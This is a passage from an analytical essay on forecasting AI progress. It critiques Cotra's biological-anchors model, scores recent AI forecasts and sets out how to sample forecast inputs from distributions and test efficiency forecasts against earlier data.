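Alexander concludes that one badly estimated parameter can ruin a good forecast, and that correcting efficiency alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. The simple division above supports this, but Cotra's full model doesn't, because of its ceilings. The medium-horizon anchor, which had the most weight, is an example. Suppose the largest run costs $1 billion in 2025, a dollar buys 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and both figures double every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed by 2022.

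- With efficiency doubling every two years, developers can afford the training run in about 2041.
- With efficiency tripling every year, it reaches its 3-OOM ceiling in 2026 and stops, so the date is still about 2041.
- With the ceiling removed as well, the date is about 2031.

Correcting only the growth rate in 2020 would have improved the model's forecast for this anchor very little, because the ceiling was just as wrong. The ceiling is also much harder to check against data.

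Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for efficiency and chip prices when it needed distributions that could change over time. The criticism is fair. A forecaster who kept Cotra's compute growth but saw a 10 per cent chance that efficiency would at least triple would have put the chance of crossing 12 OOM by 2033 at 10 per cent or more, before allowing for uncertainty about the target.

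Hobbhahn's own version still used single values, but different ones. Its best guess was that efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years. Its median was about 2036 instead of Cotra's 2052, partly because it assumed lower compute requirements and weighted the anchors differently. Even its aggressive case had efficiency at most doubling each year, well short of tripling.

Distributions also help only if they are wide enough. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes what is in effect a sensitivity test of Cotra's model, using inputs inferred from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records.

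| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1bn (2025) | $35m (2024) |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Resulting median for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

Growth in spending made the most difference, followed by chip prices. Adjusting the superforecasters' halving time for efficiency hardly changed the results, so the test did not suggest that efficiency, the input Alexander later blamed, was the main problem. One reason is that a halving time of 1.6 years means efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, and the test included no rate near threefold a year. Cotra's ceilings probably also reduced the effect. Cotra's spending forecast was far more accurate than the superforecasters',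 judging by Grok 4, which cost about $1.1 billion in 2025 at typical chip prices.

A reply to Alexander on LessWrong rejects the whole method. Multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. With five such guesses, the answer is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the product. The reply points to the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for most of the computation, and argues that a process that produced such an anchor gives little reason to trust the others. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out and that dropping them barely changes the result.

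This objection is strong against T. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had already noted that the estimates of T span more than 20 orders of magnitude, and expressed doubt that the report should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the parameters in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of around 2030. Defenders could take his result as a sign that the framework was sound, while critics could say it shows that the framework's output just reflects its user's existing beliefs.

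The objection is much weaker against a forecast of efficiency alone, because such a forecast doesn't need T and researchers can measure A every year, if imprecisely. The objection applies again if the forecaster uses the forecast to predict when a model will reach a capability that none has reached yet.

### Scoring more recent forecasts

Other forecasters, like Cotra, expected too little progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

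These misses do not justify raising every forecast by the same amount. They come from the same short boom, so they probably share a cause and provide far fewer independent observations than there are misses. They also concern benchmark scores and revenue, which can rise without any change in efficiency.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from data on AI's use inside companies. It estimates that AI completes 80 per cent of tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. Part of the gap was expected, because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

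Both can be right, because forecasters can underestimate scores on a benchmark while overestimating how well the benchmark reflects ordinary work. Revenue is harder to explain with Naam's argument. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Customers were evidently getting more use from the models than forecasters had expected, even if the models could reliably do only short tasks.

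A gap between benchmarks and real work biases an efficiency forecast only if the gap changes over time. If models always manage real tasks a thirtieth as long as the benchmark implies, the growth rate is unaffected, just as a constant error in compute estimates cancels out. With the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues found between time horizon and effective compute, a gap that doubled in a year would inflate that year's efficiency gain by a factor of e^(0.69/0.45), or 4.7. That slope also comes from benchmarks and might differ for real tasks.

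Naam's objection doesn't affect efficiency measured by training loss, because no one has to judge whether a task succeeded. It applies most to forecasts in which AI labour raises research input. Naam's evidence that the gap is widening covers only a few months at one company, so a forecaster should use it to widen the range rather than to correct the forecast.

### Drawing the inputs from distributions

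A forecaster can state uncertainty by drawing each input from a distribution, calculating an efficiency path, and repeating this thousands of times. The past rate needs an especially wide distribution. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, or yearly gains of 64 to 1.5 times. The forecaster should draw only catch-up rates or only frontier rates, because mixing them would make the difference between two quantities look like uncertainty about one.

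Some inputs constrain each other, and independent draws would ignore this. If efficiency and research input both grew steadily in the past, the difficulty exponent has to satisfy

β = λ × g_R / g_A

Suppose efficiency tripled and research input doubled every year. A simulation that drew λ = 1 and β = 0.19 separately would imply that efficiency's growth rate had been rising by 62 per cent a year, which contradicts the steady tripling we assumed. It is better to draw the two past growth rates and λ, then calculate β from them.

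Errors in estimates of compute growth and efficiency growth offset each other, so sampling the two independently would overstate the uncertainty about past growth in effective compute. Spending and efficiency may also be correlated, positively or negatively.

The next step is to find which input affects the forecast most. In this example, research input doubles every year until it reaches a ceiling and then grows by 10 per cent a year. The central values give a 153-fold efficiency gain over five years. Each row varies one input across an illustrative 80 per cent range and recalculates β to fit the past.

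| Input | Low | Central | High | Five-year gain, low to high input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past yearly efficiency gain | 2 times | 3 times | 6 times | 24-fold to 3,640-fold |
| Ceiling on research input, relative to today | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | 57-fold to 243-fold |
| Crowding exponent λ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 177-fold to 117-fold |

If the three inputs are independent, the past rate accounts for about 92 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the gain, the ceiling for 8 per cent and λ for less than 1 per cent. Over ten years, the past rate still accounts for more than four fifths. A forecaster with limited time should therefore work on measuring the past rate before refining the exponents. This ranking is specific to the example, and λ would matter much more in a forecast of the effect of a sudden cut in research budgets.

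The forecaster should report the median and an interval rather than the mean. Errors in a growth rate compound, so a few very high draws dominate the mean. In this example, the mean gain would be roughly eight times the median.

### Testing the method on earlier data

A hold-out test fits a model only to data from before a chosen date, then compares its forecasts with later data. This can show whether the model's uncertainty intervals are wide enough. Cotra's model is hard to test this way because it predicts a single event, whereas an efficiency forecast can be checked every year.

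Epoch AI's projection of training compute, for example, underestimated the largest run of 2025. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 paths, drawing a growth rate and an end date for the fast trend of the deep-learning era in each. The median for the largest run was 10^25.9 FLOP, with a range of 10^25.3 to 10^26.1. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10^26.7, which is six times the median and almost four times the top of the range. The result fell outside the range even though Epoch AI had used distributions, as Hobbhahn recommended. Perhaps the simulation gave too much weight to an early end of the trend.

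For efficiency, Cotra's rate of 1.3 times a year predicts a 3.7-fold gain from 2020 to 2025. Threefold annual growth gives a 243-fold gain, 65 times as much. Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted rate would have predicted a 13-fold gain, which is also far too low. A forecaster who treated Cotra's error in the growth rate as typical and applied it in both directions to a threefold trend would get a range of 1.3 to 6.9 times a year. One miss is weak evidence for the width of an interval, but this range is wide enough to include Epoch AI's sixfold estimate.

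A fair test of a forecasting model has to use the compute estimates that analysts had at the time, not later revisions. The forecaster should also compare the model with a simple extension of the past trend, since a more complicated model is only worth using if it predicts better than the trend does.

If the intervals are well calibrated, about four in five results should fall inside the 80 per cent intervals. Checking this takes a long record. Forecasts made a month apart for the same five-year period share almost all of their data, so they succeed or fail together. The years from 2012 to 2026 contain only two complete, non-overlapping five-year periods. One-year forecasts give 14 non-overlapping periods over the same years, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a spending ceiling or of depletion, which may take several years to appear.
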